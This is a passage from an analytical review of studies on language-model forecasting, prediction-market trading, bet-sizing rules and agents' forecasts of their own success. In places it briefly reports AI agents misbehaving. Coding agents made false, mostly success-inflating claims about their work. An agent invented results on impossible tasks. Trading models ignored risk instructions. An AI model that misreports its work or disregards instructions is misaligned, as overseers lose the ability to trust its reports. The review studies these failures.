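Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, got nearly the opposite result. They compared the general test scores of *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to follow instructions, with the agentic scores of the finished versions. The correlations were weak and mostly negative. For example, six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but their finished versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

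A negative correlation does not mean that knowledge makes a model a worse agent. Qin and colleagues compared at most 12 models, and sometimes fewer because they relied on scores that developers had published. Many of the models scored so similarly on the general tests that small changes could reverse their ranking. Developers also trained the models further in different ways after the first test, which could easily outweigh a two-point difference in knowledge.

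Qin and colleagues then wrote their own questions from records of successful agentic work. A base model is given the steps taken so far and has to pick the best next plan or write the next command. Scores on these questions correlated strongly with the finished models' results on SWE-bench Verified. The questions also test prediction, but of competent behaviour. Because software can turn such a model into an agent by carrying out each step it predicts, this kind of prediction is much harder to separate from agency than a forecast of rain.

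The third study measures forecasting directly. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended, and fundraising was still under way. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. The best model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the money raised. The human evaluators, who included experienced managers and three investors, had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45.

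Csaszar and colleagues then checked which other test scores correlated with this kind of foresight across 19 models. The correlations below are the square roots of the shares of variation they report.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level reasoning in many subjects | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solving programming problems | 0.30 |
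| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 0.20 |

Only the correlation with Humanity's Last Exam is statistically significant. The paper infers that foresight depends more on combining ideas from different subjects than on knowing facts or following rules. That is plausible, but the evidence for a difference between the tests is weak. With 19 models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.16 to 0.81 for Humanity's Last Exam and −0.18 to 0.66 for LiveCodeBench, so the two could easily have the same true correlation with foresight. LiveCodeBench is also not an agentic test, since a model doesn't have to navigate a large project or recover from its own mistakes.

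Noise in the foresight scores probably weakens all three correlations. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the tournament with 26 other projects, the models' rankings in the two tournaments correlated at only about 0.54. Scores this unreliable can be expected to correlate at no more than about √0.54, or 0.73, with any other measure, even one free of noise. Adjusting for this would raise the correlation with Humanity's Last Exam from 0.57 to about 0.77.

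These results conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues picked individual questions for how well they separated finished models, which made a correlation likely to appear. Qin and colleagues used total scores on tests where base models scored about the same, so they were likely to miss a correlation. Csaszar and colleagues compared forecasting with reasoning, knowledge and coding, but not with agentic tasks. General capability probably explains part of both the agentic and the forecasting scores, which would make the two correlate. None of the three studies measured that correlation, or how much of it would remain among equally capable models.

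### Small forecasters and strong coders

Even if forecasting and agentic scores are strongly correlated across models, a single model that forecasts very well but does very badly on agentic tasks would show that accurate forecasting does not require strong agentic capability.

Foresight-v3, a forecasting model that runs on a single graphics processor, is the most promising candidate for a model that forecasts well but is weaker at agentic tasks. Its developer, Lightning Rod (2026), reports that it ranked fourth on ForecastBench in July with an overall Brier Index of 67.7, compared with 69.3 for the superforecasters. A model that small is unlikely to match the largest models at long software tasks, but Lightning Rod reports no agentic scores for it.

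Its forecasting skill is also hard to judge from this score, because entrants can copy market prices on half the questions. An earlier model in the series, Foresight-32B, did not clearly beat Murphy's simple formula. Without market prices, the two calibration-trained models on FABENCH did about as well as they would have by always answering 50%. Small specialised forecasters may therefore depend more on other people's predictions than is apparent from their ForecastBench scores.

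If Foresight-v3 failed every task on SWE-bench Verified, that would show that a system can forecast nearly as well as superforecasters, at least when given market prices, without being able to repair software. It would not show that the model has no goals, since a chess player who loses every game may still be trying to win. It also would not show that the model would remain a poor agent after further training, or that a small forecasting model could handle questions much harder than those on ForecastBench.

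Claude Opus 5.5 comes closest to the opposite case. It beat human experts at choosing experiments on TasteVal but ranked behind GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on FABENCH when the models could search, so skill as a research agent doesn't guarantee the best forecasts. But Opus 5.5 led FABENCH without search and may have read too little when it could search, so its result is weak evidence of a lasting gap between the two skills.

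A cleaner test would compare a specialised forecaster with the general model it was trained from, using the same scaffold and agentic tasks. If the extra training improved the forecasts but left the agentic scores unchanged, differences in general capability or release date could not explain the result, because both versions would come from the same model.

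## Turning a forecast into a decision

Prediction markets can show whether a particular forecast would have led to a good decision, because researchers can score both a system's probabilities and its earnings from betting on them. Comparing models across separate tests cannot show this. A contract on a yes-or-no question pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 60 cents, a forecaster who puts the chance at 70% can buy the contract and expect to make 10 cents. One who puts it at 50% can buy the opposite contract, which pays if the event does not happen. A forecaster who only copies the price has no reason to bet, so a system has to disagree with the market in the right direction to make a profit.

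### Trading with real money

In early 2026, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) gave six frontier models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an American exchange for such contracts. Every 15 to 45 minutes for 57 days, software showed each model the current prices and its positions, let it search the web and take notes, and carried out its orders. All six lost money. In the table, a settled position is one a model held until the outcome was known.

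| Model | Return | Trades | Settled positions that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% |

Zhang and colleagues never scored the models' probabilities, so these losses don't show that accurate forecasters trade badly. Poor forecasting probably explains much of the result. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions concerned the weather, and models that won more often tended to lose less money, with a rank correlation of 0.66. But the share of winning positions is a crude measure because it ignores price. Someone who pays 90 cents for every contract loses money even if 85% of them win. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) similarly object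 to ranking forecasters by profit, because it also depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk.

Some of the losses clearly came from decisions. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February, after 17 days of correct predictions about the weather and financial markets. Five days later it lost 9% of its account in a few hours, when several related bets went wrong together. The software limited each model to putting 15% of its account into any one market, but nothing limited its total across markets that were likely to win or lose together. The models also sold most of their positions early, and generally earned less on these than on positions they held to the end. Frequent selling is expensive, because a contract that costs 50 cents to buy may sell for only 48 cents a moment later.

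Five of the models also traded on Polymarket with real money for four weeks and lost about 1.4% on average. The sixth made no trades there. Zhang and colleagues put the average loss on Kalshi in the same weeks at 22.6%, although their account figures imply a loss of about 11% from 14 February onwards. The models chose from a fixed list of markets on Kalshi but had to find their own on Polymarket, where they made about a third as many trades per day. They may have lost less on Polymarket simply because they bet less.

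### Accuracy without profit

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) tested seven models in a simulation that used news and actual buy and sell offers, recorded for thousands of Polymarket questions during one week in February 2026. Each model could skip a question or stake up to $10 on it, in proportion to its stated confidence. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 75.0% of its bets and earned 6.2%, while MiMo-V2-Flash was right on only 62.1% and earned 17.6%. The other five models lost between 9.2% and 25.2%.

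The less accurate model could earn more because a correct bet pays far more on a cheap contract than on an expensive one. A few bets on unlikely events returned over 1,000%, which also makes the ranking unreliable. MiMo's average return per trade was only 0.02 standard deviations above zero, and Gemini's was 0.01. Even across 5,000 independent trades, 0.02 standard deviations is about 1.4 standard errors, so luck could explain both profits.

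The models in Cheng and colleagues' study were evidently overconfident, although the study did not use Brier scores. Their average confidence ranged from 81% to 87%, but they were right on only 43% to 75% of their bets. Their confidence was still somewhat informative, because all seven did better when they staked more on their more confident bets than when they staked the same on each. The improvement was 0.9 to 6.5 percentage points, too little to make any of the five losing models profitable. The two profitable models earned a lower percentage return when the stakes approached $1,000, because a large order uses up the cheapest offers and the rest cost more.

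Training a model to be more accurate can reduce its profit. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model to classify the next day's Bitcoin market as rising, falling or roughly flat. The model got a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It became more accurate than the untrained version but earned less in simulated trading. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most accurate version returned −14.8%.

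Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which ignored risk and the size of price movements. A trader who is right on nine days when the price moves 1% and wrong on one day when it moves 15% is 90% accurate but loses about 6%. The model did not output probabilities, so the experiment shows only that accuracy in naming the right category does not guarantee profit. Good probabilities for each size of price movement would have been much more useful to a trader.

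*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) scored the probabilities that 23 models gave for 1,367 events on Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sport. All the models received the same news and market prices. GPT-5 had the best Brier score, at 0.184, compared with 0.187 for the market price, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers then simulated a $1 bet on each contract, on whichever side was better value according to the model's forecast. GPT-5 got back an average of 94.3 cents per dollar, a loss larger than the margin of error. A forecaster can therefore be about as accurate as the market and still lose money by betting against it.

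### How a better forecaster can lose

Part of the explanation is that Yang and colleagues bet the same amount on every contract, however much the forecast differed from the price. Suppose four contracts each cost 50 cents. A forecaster gives the first event a 90% chance and each of the others 55%. The first event happens and the other three don't. The market's squared errors add up to 1.00 and the forecaster's to about 0.92, so the forecaster is more accurate. But someone who follows the forecasts and spends $1 on each contract makes $1 on the first and loses $1 on each of the others, for a net loss of $2.

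The forecaster was right about the one large disagreement with the market and wrong about three small ones. A better rule is to bet more where the disagreement is larger. If the number of contracts is twice the difference between forecast and price, the forecaster buys 0.8 of the first contract and 0.1 of each of the others, for a profit of 0.8 × 0.50 − 3 × 0.1 × 0.50 = $0.25.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule works much more generally. The paper compares it with the *Kelly criterion*, a standard rule for choosing bet sizes that John Kelly published in 1956. Kelly betting makes a gambler's money grow as fast as possible in the long run if the gambler's probabilities are correct. When an event has several possible outcomes and the prices add up to $1, the Kelly criterion divides the gambler's money among the outcomes in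 proportion to their probabilities.

Gu and colleagues give an example with three outcomes. The table shows how many contracts a gambler with $1 would buy under each rule. A negative number means betting against the outcome.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Total expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | |
| Price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | |
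| Contracts under Kelly | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.40 | |
| Expected profit under Kelly | −0.56 | 0 | +0.28 | −0.28 |
| Contracts at twice the difference | −0.32 | +0.44 | −0.12 | |
| Expected profit at twice the difference | +0.224 | 0 | −0.084 | +0.14 |

The forecaster and the market both give a small chance to the outcome that is 80% likely. The forecaster is slightly more accurate, with an expected Brier score (the sum of squared errors for all three outcomes) 0.0624 better than the market's. Yet Kelly betting loses 28 cents per dollar on average, while the other rule makes a profit.

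Buying one contract on each outcome costs $1 and always pays $1, so the Kelly purchases are equivalent to keeping the dollar and betting 0.2 contracts against A, 2.2 on B and 0.6 against C. Kelly bets more heavily against C than against A because its bets depend on the ratio of forecast to price, which is 40% for C and 80% for A. The other rule depends on the difference between forecast and price, which is larger for A, where the forecaster's disagreement with the market is most valuable.

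This problem can arise only when a question has at least three outcomes. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast with a better expected Brier score than the price is closer to the true probability, so the true probability lies on the forecast's side of the price. Any bet on that side has a positive expected profit if trading costs nothing. But a gambler who bets on many yes-or-no questions can still lose by choosing the wrong bet sizes, as in the example with four contracts.

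### What the theorems guarantee

The profit from the difference rule follows from a piece of algebra. For an outcome with forecast *p*, price *q* and true probability *t*,

2(*p* − *q*)(*t* − *q*) = (*t* − *q*)² − (*t* − *p*)² + (*p* − *q*)².

The left side is the number of contracts times the expected profit on each. The first two terms on the right, summed over all outcomes, are the forecaster's lead over the market in expected Brier score, which Gu and colleagues call the score gap. The last term is the *divergence*, which measures how far the forecast is from the price and is never negative. In their example, the score gap of 0.0624 and the divergence of 0.0776 add up to the profit of 0.14.

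This equation leaves out the extra expense of a large order, which Gu and colleagues call the liquidity loss. Their first theorem subtracts this loss from the profit and extends the result from the Brier score to other strictly proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score only to honest reports. Each rule has a matching betting rule that uses only the forecast and the price. If the forecast beats the price on the scoring rule, and the liquidity loss is no larger than the divergence, the matching bets have a positive expected profit. For the logarithmic score, for example, the number of contracts is the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the price.

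In some older prediction markets, a formula sets the price, rather than buyers and sellers. In these markets, the divergence and the liquidity loss cancel exactly, so the expected profit equals the score gap. Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers, so profit there doesn't depend on accuracy in this simple way.

The second theorem is that these matching bets are essentially the only ones with such a guarantee. Any substantially different strategy loses money on average for some combination of forecast, price and truth in which the forecaster beats the market, even if trading is free. Two strategies count as essentially the same if one is a scaled version of the other, or if they differ only by equal purchases of every outcome. For a single yes-or-no question, the theorem therefore determines which side to bet on but not how much.

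The guarantee is only that the expected profit is positive, so a gambler who follows the rule may still make very little or have a long losing streak. It also depends on the forecaster being better than the market, which is hard to establish. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that if a forecaster's Brier score is truly 0.02 better than the market's, it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. If the results were equally noisy, an advantage of 0.003, like GPT-5's, would take more than 15,000.

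### How a worse forecaster can profit

Because the divergence is never negative, a gambler can also make money with forecasts that are less accurate than the price. In another example from Gu and colleagues, a contract costs 50 cents, the forecaster gives the event a 90% chance, and the true probability is 60%. The forecaster is off by 30 points and the market by only 10, but the forecaster is right that the contract is underpriced and makes an average of 10 cents on each one.

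A forecaster this overconfident should still be careful about bet size. On a yes-or-no contract, Kelly betting stakes a fraction (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of the gambler's money, which is 80% here. If 60% of the bets win, the expected profit on each bet is 16% of that money. But a win multiplies the money by 1.8 and a loss by 0.2, so over a long series it shrinks by about 25% per bet. Average wealth grows only because a few very lucky gamblers become extremely rich, while nearly everyone else loses almost everything.

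Many gamblers therefore stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. In this example, a quarter of it would be 20%, which happens to be the correct Kelly bet for someone who knew that the true chance was 60%. With the same forecast, the money would then grow by about 2% per bet, whereas staking the full Kelly amount leads to near-certain ruin.

### Testing the betting rule

Gu and colleagues tested the rules on 94,453 past forecasts by 18 models, assuming the bets did not move the price. Most of the models still lost money. Claude Fable 5, one of the best forecasters, earned 29.0% with the difference rule, 12.3 points from the score gap and 16.7 from the divergence. A version of GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market, which lowered its return by 15.4 points, but the divergence added 32.2 points, so it earned 16.8%.

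Full Kelly betting can be unstable even with good forecasters. Among five of the best, it lost practically the whole stake with four and made a profit of about twelve times the stake with the fifth. The difference rule made money with all five. But with simulated forecasters that did clearly worse than the market, it lost between 30% and 77%, depending on the forecaster's habits.

The team also traded on Kalshi with real money in April and May 2026. A system combining Gemini 3 with the difference rule started with $200 and traded in 129 markets over 26 trading days. It finished with $360.67 after $26.31 in fees, a return of 80%. About half its trades made money.

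This shows that the rule can be used on a real exchange, but it is weak evidence that the rule is profitable. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return falls to 24%, so much of the profit came from a few bets. The system traded small amounts and skipped types of question that language models are known to handle badly. It also adjusted its positions as forecasts and prices changed instead of always holding them to the end, and the guarantee for that strategy requires forecasts that anticipate the next price. The team attributes about 90% of the profit to forecasts that beat the price and about 10% to divergence. No second account used the same forecasts with a different betting rule, so we can't tell from the pilot how much the rule itself contributed. One of the paper's authors works for Kalshi's research arm, and Kalshi benefits if people believe forecasters can profit on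 its exchange.

### Changing the decisions but not the forecasts

*Beyond Forecasting* isolates the effect of the decision rule more cleanly. The paper presents Raven-Agent, a system that trades on Polymarket, and uses the forecasts and prices it recorded during live trading to calculate what five different rules would have earned. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always answering 50%.

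| Rule | Trades | Return | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake $10 whenever the forecast is above the price | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Make the same trades, but stake more when the gap is larger | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| Stake $10 only when the gap exceeds five points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| Stake $10 after Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
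| Stake a quarter of the Kelly amount after the same checks | 42 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

The checks reject trades when prices are out of date, the model has little confidence, few people are trading, or too much money already depends on the same event. The last check would have helped Grok 4.20 in February. Ordinary software applies the checks, so the language model cannot override them. *Beyond Forecasting* argues that this matters because the models in *Prediction Arena* often ignored the risk advice in their instructions, while the software kept them within its built-in limits.

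The worst rule in the table closely resembles the difference rule that Gu and colleagues recommend. This does not contradict their theorem, which assumes a forecaster who beats the market. When the forecasts are poor, a large disagreement with the price is often a large mistake, and betting more on it increases the loss. A trader therefore needs some idea of how good the forecasts are before choosing a rule.

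The sample is very small, and the confidence intervals probably understate the uncertainty because they treat each trade as independent, when many of the bets followed a similar pattern. In one run, the system's top three recommendations were all bets against dramatic events: a jump in the oil price, a fall in Bitcoin and the departure of the Israeli prime minister. A few quiet weeks would make all such bets win. The team that designed the winning rule also chose its competitors. In a larger set of 132 trades with equal stakes, the return after selection was 5.9%, with a confidence interval that included zero. The replay shows convincingly that results can depend heavily on the decision rule, but it is weak evidence that this rule would keep making money.

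In a similar comparison, *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) asked four models to forecast each of the tournament's 104 matches and bet up to $100 of virtual money on each. All four agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. The models' Brier scores, which add the squared errors for a win, a draw and a loss, were also nearly equal.

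| Model | Brier score | Bets | Total staked | Bets against the favourite | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 73 | $1,519 | 58% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | 55 | $1,471 | 36% | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 103 | $8,660 | 14% | +3.7% |
| Grok | 0.471 | 104 | $6,305 | 5% | +10.3% |

The models differed mainly in how they used their forecasts. Claude mentioned the betting odds in every forecast, but bet against the market's favourite more than half the time and tended to stake more when it was less confident. Grok nearly always backed the favourite and staked more when it was more confident. Gemini staked $84 on average, close to the maximum, so its balance swung widely.

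Ding and colleagues treat this as a difference in discipline, but some of it is probably luck. Favourites won more often than their odds implied, so betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, a return of about 10% and more than any of the models made. In a tournament with more upsets, Claude's bets might have done well. With 73 equal stakes and Claude's success rate, the standard error of its return would be about 14 percentage points, so even a loss of 18% could be bad luck. The clearer result is that four systems with almost the same forecasts made very different decisions.

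### A cheap gap to close

An accurate forecaster that loses money may lack only a short rule for turning forecasts into bets. The difference rule takes one subtraction and one multiplication, and limits on total exposure or on related bets take only a few more lines of code. A large gap between forecasting accuracy and trading success can therefore be easy to close, because a programmer could add the missing rule without retraining the model.

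The mathematics supports this conclusion better than the limited experiments do. A betting rule also helps only when the forecasts contain information that the price lacks, and most of the models tested seem to have little of it. Their losses on Kalshi probably came from both weak forecasts and poor decisions, and no betting rule would have fixed the forecasts.

Markets are also an unusually easy place to turn forecasts into decisions. The exchange lists the options, and the payoff of each contract is known in advance. Traders measure success in money, so they don't have to weigh profit against other goals. A small bet has almost no effect on the event, so an ordinary forecast is enough, as it is for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Each decision takes one order, and many results arrive within days, so a trader can find out fairly quickly whether a rule works.

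A company deciding whether to build a factory has none of these advantages. Its managers have to think of the alternatives themselves, such as renting a building or buying a competitor. They need to know how demand and prices would respond to each choice, and the factory's value depends on hundreds of later decisions about staff, suppliers and products. A good forecast of the national economy would help them, as it seems to have helped the Japanese firms, but no formula could convert it into a plan for the factory.

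## Testing whether AI agents can forecast their own success

A *self-forecast* is the probability an AI agent gives to its own success at a task. An agent that thinks all its plans are likely to succeed will waste time on hopeless ones and fail to ask for help when it should. Comparing self-forecasts with results directly tests whether a model can be good at prediction without being good at agentic tasks, or the reverse, because the same model makes the forecast and does the work.

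### Asking an agent about its chances

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected self-forecasts at three stages of a programming task. A separate copy of the model made each forecast, predicting the success of an agent like itself. Before the work started, the forecaster read a description of the fault and looked through the code, but could not change or run anything. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far at the quarter, halfway and three-quarter points. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished repair.

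Researchers then check which repairs work and score the forecasts much as they would score election forecasts. To measure calibration, they group forecasts with similar probabilities and find the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, with larger groups given more weight. An agent that forecasts 80% for every task and succeeds at half of them has an error of 0.30. *AUROC*, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that gives every task the same probability, as Ann did with her events, scores 0.5.

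Researchers can also infer a model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passes decisions to a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) first measured this rate when models were told how accurate their answers were likely to be. They then withheld that information, measured the rate again, and worked out which stated accuracy would have produced it. By this measure, the eight models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

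### Overconfidence in coding agents

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical repair changes about 107 lines of code across four files. The table gives each model's average forecast, with its discrimination score in brackets.

| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
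| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All nine sets of forecasts were much too optimistic. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, so always answering 50%, which scores 0.25, would have been more accurate. But the tasks were hard, and an agent that forecasts 75% for every task would look well calibrated on easier ones.

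All three models were slightly worse at distinguishing their successes from their failures after the work than before it, even though they could then see the finished repair. The difference could be chance. The 95% confidence intervals for Claude's score, 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards, overlap heavily. If the difference is real, a plausible repair probably distracts the model from what made the task difficult. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After it saw a tidy repair, its estimate rose to 82%, but the repair failed.

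Forecasts made during the work were not much better. Confidence fell over time in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% to 17%, below its true success rate, so it went from overconfident to underconfident without getting better at predicting which runs would succeed. Gemini did get better at this, with its score rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

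Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was correct, reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one example, a one-line repair failed after the ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the repair only a 25% chance.

For GPT, though, the new instruction lowered forecasts for good and bad repairs almost equally, by 11 and 12 points. A simple formula that lowered all the original forecasts would have improved calibration more. Gemini lowered its forecasts by 18 points for bad repairs and 5 for good ones, and Claude by 16 and 8. This suggests that both models found real faults, although neither difference is statistically significant. The bug hunt also cost about twice as much per task.

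Other studies also find overconfidence. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found it in every model they tested, and in several it worsened during a task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 339 false claims that coding agents made about their work and found that 69% overstated success. Weak discrimination is less widespread. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models that controlled agents in physical or simulated surroundings and judged their own progress. Their discrimination scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.93, so confidence was a good guide to the reliability of some judgements.

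### Tools that reveal mistakes and tools that hide them

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools make a model more overconfident. They compared three versions of a small language model: one without tools, one told to use a tool, and one trained to use it. The tool was web search for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. The table shows average confidence on questions that all three got wrong, so lower is better.

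| Questions | Tool | No tool | Told to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Web search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Web search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Running code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | Running code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A search nearly always returns results that look relevant because they share words with the question, and there is no signal when they don't support the model's answer. A faulty program often stops with an error message, which is evidence of a mistake. This feedback is only partial, because a program can run without errors and calculate the wrong thing. The trained version was still 87% to 89% confident in its wrong mathematical answers.

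The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the kind of question changed along with the tool. A better test would be to add a warning to searches that find nothing useful and see whether confidence falls. Search still improved answers on Natural Questions, where the trained search version got 43% right, compared with 16% without search. It also improved forecasts of world events on FABENCH.

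Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, studied how agents forecast their own performance in scientific work. Agents had to find a specialist model, such as one that estimates the redshift of galaxies from images, work out how to run it, and predict the score they would get. On average, their predictions were too high. Telling them more about the task reduced the error, and giving them a full recipe reduced it most.

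Telling agents to check their work made little difference. Even when the instructions forbade them to submit without convincing evidence, about three quarters of runs checked only the format of the answer. A tool that scored the current answer helped much more. With one mid-sized model, it cut the average overestimate from 9% to 0.2% of the gap between what the general model could score alone and what the specialist could score. The agents' results also improved. Because the tool gives the agent its score, it doesn't improve foresight. In practice, though, a developer may be able to provide a weaker check, such as a set of examples with known answers.

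Claude Sonnet 5's forecasts had almost no average error even without the tool, but it did slightly worse on the tasks than a large Qwen model that overestimated its scores by 9% of the gap. A small average error can conceal larger errors in both directions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated GPT-5-mini's prediction of its own accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but for particular groups of decisions the prediction ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

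### The cost of overconfidence

Suppose an agent can attempt a task or ask a person for help. Success is worth 1, failure costs 0.5, and asking for help is worth 0. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth

*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5*p* − 0.5,

which is positive only if *p* is above one third. An agent that succeeds 22% of the time, as Gemini did, loses 0.17 per attempt on average and should ask for help. If it believes its chance is 77%, it expects to gain 0.655 and makes the attempt. Lowering its belief to 62%, Gemini's average after the bug hunt, would not change the decision.

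The table extends the example to 100 tasks, of which the agent would complete 22.

| Agent's forecasts | Tasks attempted | Expected total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% for every task | 100 | +65.5 | −17 |
| 22% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% for 30 tasks and 10% for 70 | 30 | +7.5 | +7.5 |

The second and third agents are both perfectly calibrated. Calibration saves the second agent from a loss, but that agent never attempts a task. The third makes a profit because its forecasts also partly distinguish the tasks it can do from those it can't. If asking for help cost more than 0.17, the second agent would do better to attempt everything, so overconfidence costs the most when help costs little and mistakes cost a lot.

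This example assumes that agents act on their forecasts. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, so the bad decisions came from overly optimistic estimates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found more variation in the decision rule itself. GPT-5-mini asked for help half the time when its answers were about 53% accurate, while GPT-5-nano asked for help half the time when its answers were about 91% accurate. They then trained a small model to write out the expected loss from a mistake before deciding. It made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of decision left out of its training, as long as it was told how accurate it was likely to be. Like a betting rule, the decision rule is easy to add once the probability estimate is accurate.

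In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 tasks that they had made impossible, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84% of 64 tasks, but it also stopped and gave the correct reason without inventing a result in only 41%. Changes to the scaffold raised a similar score from 45% to 94% on the tasks used to choose those changes. In a separate customer-service test, the same approach brought no improvement on new impossible tasks, and the agent completed only 28% of possible tasks, down from 59%. An agent can therefore forecast correctly and still act badly, and fixing this in one setting may not fix it in another.

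### Training on success and failure

An agent's own attempts provide the data to train its self-forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence *c* that the whole attempt would succeed. It made six attempts at each task, and the result of each attempt became the label *Y* for all its steps: 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each forecast then earned a reward of

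1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

If an attempt fails, a step where the agent forecast a 70% chance of success earns 0.51, and a step where it forecast 20% earns 0.96. This reward is one minus the Brier score, so it also rewards honest forecasts. The training rewarded success too, and made the actions and forecasts from better-than-average attempts more likely. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, each with an added term to spread the forecasts out or keep them away from 0% and 100%.

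| Measure in ALFWorld | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20.1% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| Expected calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Discrimination, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Success rate for the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |

The agent got better at forecasting its own success but not at completing tasks. Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that failure is common. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that forecast 6% at every step would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.05, as good as the trained agents' scores. The gains in discrimination are smaller but are better evidence that the agent learned something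 about particular tasks.

The trained agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the trained agents were no better than the untrained one at telling them apart. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent did get better at telling them apart in the first few steps, and its success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2%. The training rewarded success directly, so the higher success rate doesn't show that better self-forecasts made the agent more capable.

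A badly designed reward can improve self-forecasts by making the agent worse at its task. Xuan and colleagues gave models 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of their stated confidence. The smallest model's calibration error on Natural Questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy halved, from 43% to 22%. Under this rule, an agent that has a 20% chance of being right and honestly reports it can expect only 0.04 points. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0, so the agent gains little by trying to answer correctly. When they changed the rule so that any correct answer scored higher than any wrong one, accuracy recovered to 46%, with a calibration error of 0.30.

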